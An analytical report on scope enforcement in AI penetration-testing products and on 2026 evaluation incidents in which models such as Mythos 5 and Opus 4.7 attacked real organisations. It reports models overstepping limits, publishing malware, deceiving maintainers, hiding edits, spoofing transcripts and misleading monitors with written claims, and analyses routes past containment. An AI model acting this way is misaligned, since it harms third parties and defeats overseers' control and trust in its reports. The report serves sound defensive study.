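The proxy can also limit actions on a permitted site. Many applications use GraphQL, in which requests for different operations can go to the same address, with the operation named inside the request. Escape reads that name and can, for example, refuse every operation that starts with "delete". New test profiles also come with rules against logging out, changing passwords and deleting users, and the customer can edit or remove these rules.

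Escape's three layers of control (the prompt, the software and the proxy) protect against an agent that makes a bad choice, but they all depend on the same scope. In standard mode, which Escape recommends for most engagements, the product can add related systems that the customer didn't list, such as services that the website's pages call. If it wrongly added a system, all three layers would probably permit an attack on it. Strict mode avoids this mistake, but the customer has to list every necessary system.

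Escape describes how the proxy handles web requests but not what happens if the agent's code opens a database connection or a remote login, so a customer should ask whether a filter blocks those connections.

### Aikido's near misses

Aikido has published a few examples of agents trying to leave their scope. In the most serious, mentioned earlier, the network control stopped an agent from reaching a production system. Production systems are out of scope unless a customer explicitly selects them, and Shah writes that someone reviews and acknowledges that choice before the test runs.

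The blocked attempt is evidence that the filter refused one forbidden destination and that a control outside the model was necessary. Shah calls it proof that the guardrails work, but gives no date and no count of similar attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. A log of blocked requests also wouldn't include any that got through.

Leaving scope seems to be a recurring problem for testing agents. *AI Pentesting* describes agents that are told to test a staging site, a copy for trying out changes, but sometimes follow links to production. Others follow a link to a site such as Reddit and treat it as part of the customer's application. Instructions to stay on the application don't help in that case, because the agent has mistaken the other site for the application.

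*AI Pentesting* also describes agents that appeared to have run commands on a target but had run them on their own machine. An agent that made this mistake and carried on would explore the vendor's system and report the results as the customer's. Aikido limits the harm by running each agent in a separate environment with no access to Aikido's internal network. It also tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it.

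None of these examples involves pivoting, which Aikido's filter can't detect. If a staging site used the live patient database, an agent that took over the site could reach patient records through it. Aikido advises customers to test only systems without real customer data, and in this case that advice matters more than the filter.

### Internal networks and address ranges

Horizon3's *Internal Pentesting with NodeZero* describes NodeZero starting as an intruder already inside the network, then using stolen credentials, exposed data and software flaws to move between machines. A rule against lateral movement would defeat the purpose of the test, so the customer has to limit where NodeZero goes.

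Horizon3's *Run an Internal Pentest* offers several ways to set the boundary:

- The customer can list address ranges to include and exclude.
- The "full private IP space" option includes every private IPv4 address, about 17.9 million in total.
- "Intelligent scope" starts with the block of 65,536 addresses around the machine that runs NodeZero, then expands into neighbouring blocks of 512 for as long as it keeps finding devices.
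- "Auto-expand scope" adds any other devices that NodeZero discovers.

Suppose the clinic's internal addresses all start with 10.20, and a private link connects the clinic to the laboratory, whose addresses start with 10.21.0. Intelligent scope would start with the clinic's block and could then expand into the laboratory's, because the blocks are adjacent. The full private option would include the laboratory from the start. The clinic could exclude the laboratory's addresses, but only if it remembered the link, and the test is partly meant to find forgotten links.

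This reverses the usual advice to refuse anything not explicitly permitted. It can be a reasonable choice for a company that owns everything its network can reach, since an exact list would leave out machines the company has forgotten. But the software can't determine who owns a machine from its address. The clinic should use its own firewall to block the link to the laboratory before turning on any option that expands the scope.

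Horizon3's documents are unclear about what NodeZero does outside a fixed range. A table in Horizon3's *Deployment Strategy* lists "anything outside the prescribed scope" among the things NodeZero won't act on, but a note in the same document adds that NodeZero avoids out-of-scope systems "unless explicitly chained or vulnerable". Read literally, the note would let NodeZero attack an out-of-scope machine because it was vulnerable. Horizon3 may mean something narrower, but a customer should get the answer in writing before including a network next to a sensitive one.

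XBOW is mainly a web-testing product, but it can also move from a compromised system to others. XBOW's *Impact demonstration* describes three levels for what the product does after it finds a serious flaw. At "Off", XBOW stops once it has confirmed the flaw. At "Moderate", the default, it explores what the flaw allows but doesn't move to other systems. At "Deep", it uses captured credentials and moves to other machines. XBOW tells customers to choose "Deep" only with explicit authorisation for activity across systems.

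The documents don't explain whether or how XBOW's list of domains applies to connections from a captured machine. XBOW also keeps the last level a customer saved for each application. If the clinic allowed "Deep" for one carefully prepared test, the next test of the same application would start at that level unless somebody changed it.

### Approving and stopping a run

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes the company's system, which checks every action against the scope. Its agents report out-of-scope discoveries without probing them, and a human tester approves every dynamic test (one that interacts with the running application).

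This is the strictest arrangement of the six, though a tired tester could start approving actions out of habit. Rapid7 plans to let low-risk, read-only actions run without approval in some settings. Its post doesn't explain whether the scope check is ordinary code or another instruction to a model.

In the other products, a person mostly intervenes after something has gone wrong. Aikido's customers can cancel a test at any time, which ends all its activity, and Escape has a kill switch and a maximum test duration. XBOW's *Monitor assessment* describes buttons to pause or cancel a test, and automatic pauses if the target becomes unhealthy. XBOW also has a Monitor role for people who may need to stop a test in an emergency. The role lets them pause a test but not start it again, so a company can safely give it to staff who don't run tests.

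The agents' speed limits how useful these buttons are. XBOW suggests starting at 250 requests per second, so if someone takes two minutes to notice a problem and press Pause, the agents can send another 30,000 requests. XBOW doesn't allow changes to domain scopes or protected URLs during a run, which stops anyone from widening them under pressure. It also means that if the clinic withdraws a system halfway through, it has to cancel the test and start a new one.

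The table summarises the vendors' statements. "Not stated" means that the documents discussed above don't cover the point, though the vendor may cover it elsewhere, such as in a contract.

| Product | Proof of ownership | How the customer enters scope | Where the product enforces it | Newly found hosts | Pivoting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | Not stated | Domains with three labels; protected URLs | Network; some exclusions are only guidance | Proposed before the run; unlisted domains blocked during it | Only at the "Deep" level | Pause, cancel, automatic pauses |
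| Aikido | DNS record or hosted file | Attackable and reachable domains | Network; instructions protect reachable domains | Blocked, with automatic exceptions | Not stated | Pause or cancel |
| Escape | Not stated | URLs, a mode and a blocklist | Prompt, software and proxy | Standard mode can add related systems; strict mode blocks them, with exceptions | Not stated | Kill switch, maximum duration |
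| AWS Security Agent | DNS record, hosted file, private address or support case | Target URLs, excluded paths, accessible domains | Not stated; the customer's firewall also applies to private targets | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NodeZero | Not stated | Address ranges, exclusions, AWS accounts | Not stated | Added automatically under some options | Yes, by design | Maximum duration; manual stop not stated |
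| Rapid7's internal system | Not stated | Authorised scope, split into parts | Check before every action; mechanism not stated | Reported, not probed | Not stated | Tester approves each dynamic test; stop control not stated |

### Independent checks

Few outsiders have published tests of these claims. The clearest example is researcher Richard Fan's work on AWS Security Agent, reported in IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026). Fan defeated the ownership check, so the product tested websites he didn't control. He also ran commands in the agent's environment and gained more access there than AWS intended.

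AWS documents its ownership check more thoroughly than any of the other five vendors, but the check still failed. Customers can use a detailed description to decide what to test, but it isn't evidence that the control works. Fan also concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves from unauthorised tests of this kind and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards.

Two of his other findings concern effects on permitted systems, which even a perfect list of domains would not have prevented. The agent sometimes used a more aggressive technique than it needed to confirm a flaw. When he gave it an application that exposed users' passwords, it copied the passwords into its findings.

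IANS's advisers recommend rechecking ownership before every target and action, and keeping the controls outside the model. They also note that harmful traffic from a hosted test may appear to come from the customer's own cloud account.

Surveys give only indirect evidence of how often testing products leave their scope. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study in which 53 per cent of organisations reported that AI agents exceeded their intended permissions at least occasionally, but that figure covers AI agents in general. Customers also have little reason to publicise scope violations, because they may share the blame.

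The software security organisation OWASP released the first version of its Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard in April 2026. The standard has 173 requirements, 26 of which concern scope enforcement. The first few cover checking the rules of engagement, private address ranges and wildcards, where the products above could all go wrong. Astra, which promotes the standard as a way to evaluate vendors, describes a basic tier of 72 requirements for a product that stays in scope, stops immediately and leaves an audit trail. The requirements give buyers good questions to ask, but somebody still has to test whether each product meets them.

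CodeWall's *Guardrails* reports that its product holds a certificate called Adversarial Cyber Agent Proof, which an agent can't get if it fails a test of scope adherence. CodeWall calls the certification independent but doesn't name the organisation behind it or give its own results, so the certificate adds little to the company's word. Sprocket is more careful, describing its own framework as a self-assessment and acknowledging that nobody has yet validated it independently across several vendors.

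Until better evidence exists, customers can test the boundary themselves. Sprocket's framework requires a check against known out-of-scope targets before each engagement. The clinic could set up a decoy website on a domain it owns but leaves off the list, link to it from the booking site and watch the decoy's logs during the test. For NodeZero, it could put a decoy machine at an excluded address. A visit to either decoy would show that the boundary had failed, without harming anyone. If the agents never tried to reach the decoy, the test would not show whether the filter works, so the customer should also ask the vendor for its record of blocked attempts.

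## Security evaluations in which models reached real systems

Vendors of automated tests rarely publish their failures, but in 2026 several AI developers and a government institute published theirs. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack, often with the filters that normally block such work switched off. That July, some of them discovered that models in these evaluations had attacked real organisations. Their reports describe both what they told the models and what the network allowed, so the incidents provide evidence about both controls on real targets.

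On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left an isolated environment through an internal service it allowed them to use, and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic searched its own records in response.

### Anthropic's exercises without internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems. Four of the six intrusions were against the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The two victims it had contacted by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

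Six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how often Claude disobeys, because the review covered any run in which Claude could have got online. Most of those runs probably gave it no reason to try.

Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied the environments for all six runs. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a machine and find a hidden code. Anthropic's prompt told the models that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. It didn't tell them which systems were in scope or where they could look for the code. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew.

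In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in the same partner's exercises. The first search had missed the incident because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other case as severe. The seven affected runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

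### When the target looked real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name and broke into that company's web application. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account.

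In all four runs against this company, Opus wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, though in two it also argued that the company must be part of the exercise. Recognizing that the system was real did not lead Opus to stop any of the runs, and the one Anthropic studied ended its attack only when the application stopped responding. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

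Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, tried to reach its fictional target through a supply-chain attack, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point tried to get money to pay for a phone number. The package was public for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

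Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and was "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could reach was simulated, and never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners installed the package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and left a remote-control program. Later it saw the name of a company it recognised, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

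In July, Anthropic presented this stop as a cautiously encouraging sign because the newest model had behaved best. But when Anthropic replayed the moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline and tried to end the task with the designated command. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, and seven later attempts to give up failed too. The model then broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator rights, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission.

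In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to think the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic now describes its models' reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and their behaviour as reckless. It also admits that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

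The later account is more convincing because it is based on experiments. But Anthropic ran them on its own models and relied heavily on other language models to grade the results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

### AISI's test with internet access

In AISI's incident, unlike Anthropic's, internet access had been turned on deliberately so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions targeting real people and organisations, spread over ten runs.

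The prompt listed what was in and out of scope but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not thought such rules were clearly necessary for models trained to behave safely.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. One member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

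An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol also opened a server on its own machine to the internet. The server held attack code for software on the range, but that part of Sol's plan didn't work.

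AISI has found no real-world harm, though it admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These runs were not independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind. Mythos 5 might therefore start such behaviour without help less than 21 per cent of the time.

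In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. This probably made violations more likely, as dead ends did in ScopeBench, but it can't fully explain them, because agents also left scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

The first unauthorised action took place on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the evaluation itself, so the agents had kept running for about three days after the first unauthorised action.

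### The other companies

OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular during a capture-the-flag exercise. Its models believed they had no internet access because they had been told so in their instructions. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account on 4 August.

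Two developers' models made much the same mistake in one supplier's environments. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other AI developers. A supplier that serves several developers can pass one configuration error on to all of them, and a developer that checks only its own systems won't find it.

### Which control was missing

The table lists the controls each operator had in place. The last column is inference, because nobody has rerun the incidents with the missing control added. But Anthropic states that its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

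| Incident | Controls in place | What failed | Missing control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Statement that there was no internet access; planned isolation | The attack machine had a direct internet connection | Outbound filter on the attack machine |
| Mythos 5 | The same | Credentials found in the exercise gave access to the internet | Filter around the whole exercise |
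| Internal research model | The same | The target machines had internet access | Filter on the target machines |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The same, and a command for giving up | The target machines had internet access; the command didn't work | Filter on the target machines |
| AISI | List of networks in scope; sandbox around AISI's own systems; general security monitoring | No rule for the internet; the alert came after three days | Filter that permits only the necessary downloads |
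| OpenAI at Irregular | Statement that there was no internet access; planned isolation | The environment was connected to the internet | Filter around the whole exercise |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation with one permitted internal service | The permitted service | Software store with no internet connection |

A filter on the attack machine alone would have stopped only some of these agents. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out by pivoting through the exercise's target machines. A practice network therefore needs filters on its targets as strict as those on the agent's own machine.

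AISI's sandbox worked as intended, since no agent attacked AISI's other systems. But it did not protect the open-source project or the people who received messages, because agents could reach them through a connection that AISI had left open on purpose.

A filter in AISI's test could have limited the agents to read-only access to a short list of software sites. They could still have downloaded tools, but the filter would probably have blocked most of what Mythos 5 did.

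Narrower credentials would have helped less, because the agents mostly used accounts they had opened themselves or credentials they had found.

For the early Opus 4.6, a working command for giving up might have been enough. Anthropic later tested something similar by telling the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays starting just after it lost its target, the model gave up within four turns every time. An operator can easily add this instruction, which, like the leg-up in European financial tests, gives a stuck agent a permitted option.

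Monitoring might have stopped the incidents earlier. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the old transcripts. A new one, which blocks an action before it runs if the model seems to be leaving its environment, reliably caught the behaviour. An older one, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. The figure rose to about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

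Removing the agent's reasoning from what a monitor reads does not always improve the monitor. The same monitor would probably have missed the harm the internal research model was causing if that model hadn't written about it. An operator can run two monitors, one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't, and stop the run if either raises an alert.

### Whether a clearer prompt would have been enough

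In its July post, Anthropic wrote that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. It gave this as an example of a simple fix and also called for stronger isolation and monitoring. If the claim is true, adding a few sentences to the prompt would have spared all three victims.

Anthropic's later experiments support it for one model and weaken it for another. The researchers took the record of an incident, edited it at a point shortly before a harmful action, and let the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of these reruns in which the model went ahead.

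| Model | What the researchers added | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record showing a real, long-established company | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Message in the instructions prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the scope, three turns earlier | 60% |
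| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the scope, one turn earlier | 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the scope, immediately before | 10% |

Opus had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that made no difference. It had assumed that it was authorised, and it usually stopped when the researchers corrected that assumption. It carried on after the notice 23 per cent of the time, but in most of those cases it only read pages. A clear scope statement would therefore probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident.

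Mythos 5 was harder to keep in scope with instructions. The effect of an explicit reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope faded within three of the model's own turns. Evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that its target might be real, but no less likely to act. Only a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet made it abandon its original route in every rerun. In 22 per cent of those reruns, it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

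The researchers added the reminders late, when the model had already committed to a plan. A rule at the start of a run would come before any plan, which might make it more effective, but it would also be hundreds of actions old by the time the agent got stuck. The reminder experiment can't show which effect is larger.

Anthropic tested more directly whether a written scope restrains models, using simulated exercises with no solution inside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The program running the simulations was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary evaluation. The models were also right when they concluded that the environment was fake. But a written scope was clearly not enough in these exercises, even for the newer models.

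TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI's experts specified that there was a real person on the other side. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement worked. The two teams may have used different wording or intervened at different points, but a news article isn't enough evidence to tell which explains the difference.

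AISI's July prompt stated a scope, but agents still left it. In the simulation with GPT-6 Astra, a rule excluding everything not listed cut attacks by about four-fifths. If AISI had added such a rule and it had cut violations by the same proportion, the share of Mythos 5's runs with violations would have fallen from 21 to about 4 per cent. Assuming the runs were independent, there would still have been about an 83 per cent chance of at least one violation in 43 runs.

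This is the main argument for containment, because evaluators run the same exercise hundreds or thousands of times. AISI concludes in its report that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Containment also failed. Irregular's environments were supposed to be sealed but had an ordinary open connection, and OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that permitted access to only one service. An engineer could have found the fault at Irregular before the first run by trying to reach an outside machine. Once such a check passes, the result holds for every model and every run until someone changes the network, whereas testing a prompt gives only an estimate for one model in one situation.

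Evaluators should rely on containment first, but still write the scope down carefully because the prompt still applies if the network controls fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the first sentence still forbids access, but the second becomes false, and the model may take whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

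Containment makes tests less realistic. AISI enabled internet access to see what models could do under a real attacker's conditions, and a sealed test can't measure skills that depend on access to outside systems. A test on a client's live network can't be completely sealed off, so instructions matter more there than in a laboratory.

### What the organisations changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review turned up the first suspicious transcripts. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It built the blocking monitor described above, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and then restarted them.

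It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real runs begin.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
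- State the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it leaves scope.

External evaluations resumed under these rules by the end of August. The second and third practices respond directly to the summer's incidents. The internal research model's target shut down partway through the exercise, so the third practice would have helped in that case only if the evaluators had also checked that the exercise stayed solvable throughout.

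AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action while an evaluation runs. It is also checking that tasks have a permitted solution. In August it planned to require a justification each time someone wanted internet access. TecnoAndroid reports that AISI has since decided to run future evaluations offline.

Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to its environment and is writing a paper on containment. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers, but its August post doesn't include any finished rules.

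Anthropic has also changed how it trains models. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls that decision a mistake. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could not be solved without leaving it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

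This is a large improvement, but 3.1 per cent of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56 crossings. Results vary a lot between tests. In a simulated sandbox test that Anthropic published in September, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, but in another test two months later it crossed the boundary in a fifth of scenarios. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.2 more often produced text suggesting that it might be in a test, so its behaviour in a real engagement is harder to predict.

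### Outside reviews

Most of this account comes from the organisations that had the incidents. METR, an independent body that evaluates AI models, has begun to check it.

The most complete published review of a security evaluation in which models reached real systems concerns the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, and published their findings on 26 August. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need records that the agents cannot reach, such as network logs, to compare with the transcripts.

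METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its conclusions by mid-November 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers how the company uses AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

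METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, but on much weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Reviewers working only from the report can assess Anthropic's reasoning, but they can't find incidents that Anthropic overlooked, such as the one involving the early Opus 4.6 that its first search missed.

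AISI wanted METR to review its incident too, and in August the two were still working out what the review would cover.

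## Which kinds of lateral movement each control prevents

In the evaluation incidents, agents went out of scope by different routes. Opus 4.7 connected directly from its attack machine to a real company's website. Two other models went through machines they had already taken over, and Mythos 5 relied on strangers installing its package. A control that blocks one of these routes may not block the others, so an operator has to know which routes each control covers.

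### Seven kinds of crossing

A crossing is any contact, login or effect outside the scope. With two more details, the clinic engagement illustrates every kind. A physiotherapist who rents rooms at the clinic also uses W for bookings and patient records, and has not agreed to the test. B sends appointment reminders through an outside text-message company, using a key stored on B.

- Direct contact: the agent connects from A to an excluded host, such as D.
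- Pivoting out of scope: the agent takes over B, which it may do, and makes B connect to D.
- Drift: the agent aims a tool at W, but a redirect or a changed name lookup takes the connection to L.
- Found credential, in-scope address: the agent finds the physiotherapist's password on B, logs in through S and opens those patients' records on W.
- Found credential, outside service: the agent uses the key from B to log in to the text-message company.
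- Effect carried by others: the agent puts a harmful file in a folder that the clinic shares with the laboratory, and a technician there opens it. A public service can carry an effect too. Sprocket Security warns of agents that leak what they have found through something as ordinary as a web search query.
- Forbidden action: the agent deletes the queue of new bookings on B, which is in scope.

This comparison includes direct contact, drift and forbidden actions because they break the same agreement and the operator relies on the same controls to stop them. They are not strictly lateral movement, because the agent hasn't moved from a system it has entered to another.

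### What each control covers

In the table below, "Prevents" assumes that the control is set up correctly and that the agent can't change it. "Prevents if" adds a condition. "No effect" means the control doesn't affect whether the crossing happens, though it may still reduce the harm. ScopeBench counts a blocked attempt as a violation, but this table counts only crossings that succeed.

Controls inside the target are the firewalls and login rules that the clinic sets on its own network.

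| Kind of crossing | Instructions | Tool wrapper | Outbound filter on A | Narrow issued credentials | Controls inside the target | Effect limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Less likely | Prevents if no shell on A | Prevents | No effect | Prevents if the clinic's firewall is on the route | No effect |
| Pivoting out of scope | Less likely | Prevents if no shell on A or B, and no call names a second host | No effect | No effect | Prevents if the clinic can close the link | No effect |
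| Drift | Less likely | Prevents if no shell on A, and the tool uses the checked address | Prevents if it checks both name and address | No effect | Prevents if the clinic's firewall is on the route | No effect |
| Found credential, in-scope address | Less likely | Prevents if no shell on A or B, and it checks the account | Prevents if it reads the account name and the login leaves from A | No effect | Prevents if S accepts only test accounts from A, W and B | Prevents if it covers every account |
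| Found credential, outside service | Less likely | Prevents if no shell on A or B | Prevents if W and B can't reach the service | No effect | Prevents if A can't reach the service | No effect |
| Effect carried by others | Less likely | Prevents if no shell on A or B, and no tool publishes or sends | Prevents if no permitted system can publish or send | No effect | Prevents if A can't publish or send | Prevents if it covers A, W and B |
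| Forbidden action | Less likely | Prevents if no shell on A or B, and a rule names the action | Prevents if it reads the request and a rule names the action | Prevents if the agent uses only the issued account | No effect | Prevents if the agent can't take over the system that enforces it |

Only one of the 42 cells is an unconditional "Prevents".

**Instructions.** The evidence behind "Less likely" is uneven. Of the 30 tasks in Caldwell and colleagues' ScopeBench, five test authorisation and role boundaries, such as reusing a found credential, three involve another customer's data, three involve side effects, and only two involve a pivot between hosts. None depends on outsiders passing on an effect, though AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks do. Instructions probably help least against drift, because the agent often chooses only W and the tool goes on to L within the same call.

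**Tool wrapper.** Every cell in this column holds only if the agent has no general shell access on A, since a shell would let it bypass the wrapper. Most cells also require the wrapper to permit only fixed commands on B. Otherwise the agent could use B to open D's database, log in with the text-message key or delete the bookings. To prevent pivoting, the wrapper must also refuse calls to W that name a second host, since some websites will fetch a page from any machine a visitor names.

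To prevent drift, the wrapper has to give the tool the same address it checked and turn off automatic redirects. At S, the wrapper has to check the account as well as the machine, or it will allow a login with the physiotherapist's password. To prevent effects carried by others, the operator must leave out every tool that publishes, sends messages or writes to the shared folder. To prevent forbidden actions, the operator must write a rule against each one in advance.

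The outbound filter prevents direct contact no matter which programs the agent runs, but B's connection to D never passes through it. To prevent drift, the filter needs to check both names and addresses, since websites can share an address and a name can move to a new one.

To stop the agent from using the physiotherapist's password at S, the filter must include a proxy that decrypts logins and accepts only the test account. That covers logins from A, but once the agent controls B, it can log in from there. The filter can also block A from connecting to the text-message company, but B contacts that company every day. The filter can't stop effects carried by others if any permitted system can publish or send, and B can do both. A proxy could also refuse requests to W that cancel bookings, but it couldn't interpret every command that the agent sends to B over a permitted connection, so the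 agent could still delete the queue there.

**Narrow issued credentials** affect only forbidden actions. If the clinic issues a test account that can view bookings but not cancel them, the agent can't cancel any while it uses that account. It gets other rights if it takes over B or finds another account.

This column looks weak partly because the list of crossings doesn't include misuse of a broad issued credential. If the clinic had given the agent an administrator's password, narrowing that access would be one of the most useful controls. But if the agent's account is too narrow for its job, the agent is more likely to try another account it finds.

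**Controls inside the target.** The clinic's firewall can stop A from contacting D, directly or through drift, if the connection has to cross it. It can't protect L if A connects to the laboratory over the internet. To prevent pivoting, the clinic has to close the link from B to D or, if that would stop bookings it can't do without, at least the link from D to L.

To limit what an agent can do with credentials it finds, MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) suggests restricting authentication material, such as tokens and password hashes, to its expected contexts. At the clinic, S could accept logins from A, W and B only for the test accounts. This doesn't stop an agent that steals a session the physiotherapist has already opened, because the agent doesn't need to log in. MITRE also suggests tying a token cryptographically to a secret on its owner's device, which would help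 in that case.

Blocking an outside service takes both the operator's filter and the clinic's firewall. The clinic can stop B from contacting the text-message company, but the agent could copy the key to A and use it there. The operator can block connections from A but not from B. Together, the two controls also prevent publishing and messaging, provided that the clinic closes the shared folder too. Firewalls don't prevent forbidden actions on B, since the agent is supposed to reach B.

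**Effect limits.** During the test, the clinic could hide the physiotherapist's records from every account that logs in to W. The agent could still log in with the found password, which would itself be out of scope, but it couldn't open another customer's data. Limiting only the test account would leave those records open.

A ban on publishing and messaging has to cover every machine the agent controls. The clinic can make the shared folder read-only and send reminders to a test number, but the operator has to restrict A. If W refuses all cancellations during the test, the agent can cancel bookings through W only by taking it over and removing the restriction.

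### Checking for missing kinds

The seven kinds come from the clinic and the incidents, so they may be incomplete. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques, is a useful check. Its lateral movement category listed nine techniques in May 2026, and seven of them fit the kinds above. Exploiting a remote service, logging in with a valid account, taking over a session and using stolen authentication material are all ways to pivot or use a found credential. Copying tools between machines supports a pivot. Deceiving colleagues from a captured account and planting content in shared storage are effects carried by others.

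The other two are harder to match to a control. Organisations use software deployment tools to install programs and run commands on many machines at once. Suppose the clinic has such a server, M, and includes it in the scope. Every machine, including D, contacts M each hour and carries out whatever instructions it finds. An agent that took over M could change D without M opening a connection to it, so a firewall rule that stopped M from connecting to D would not help.

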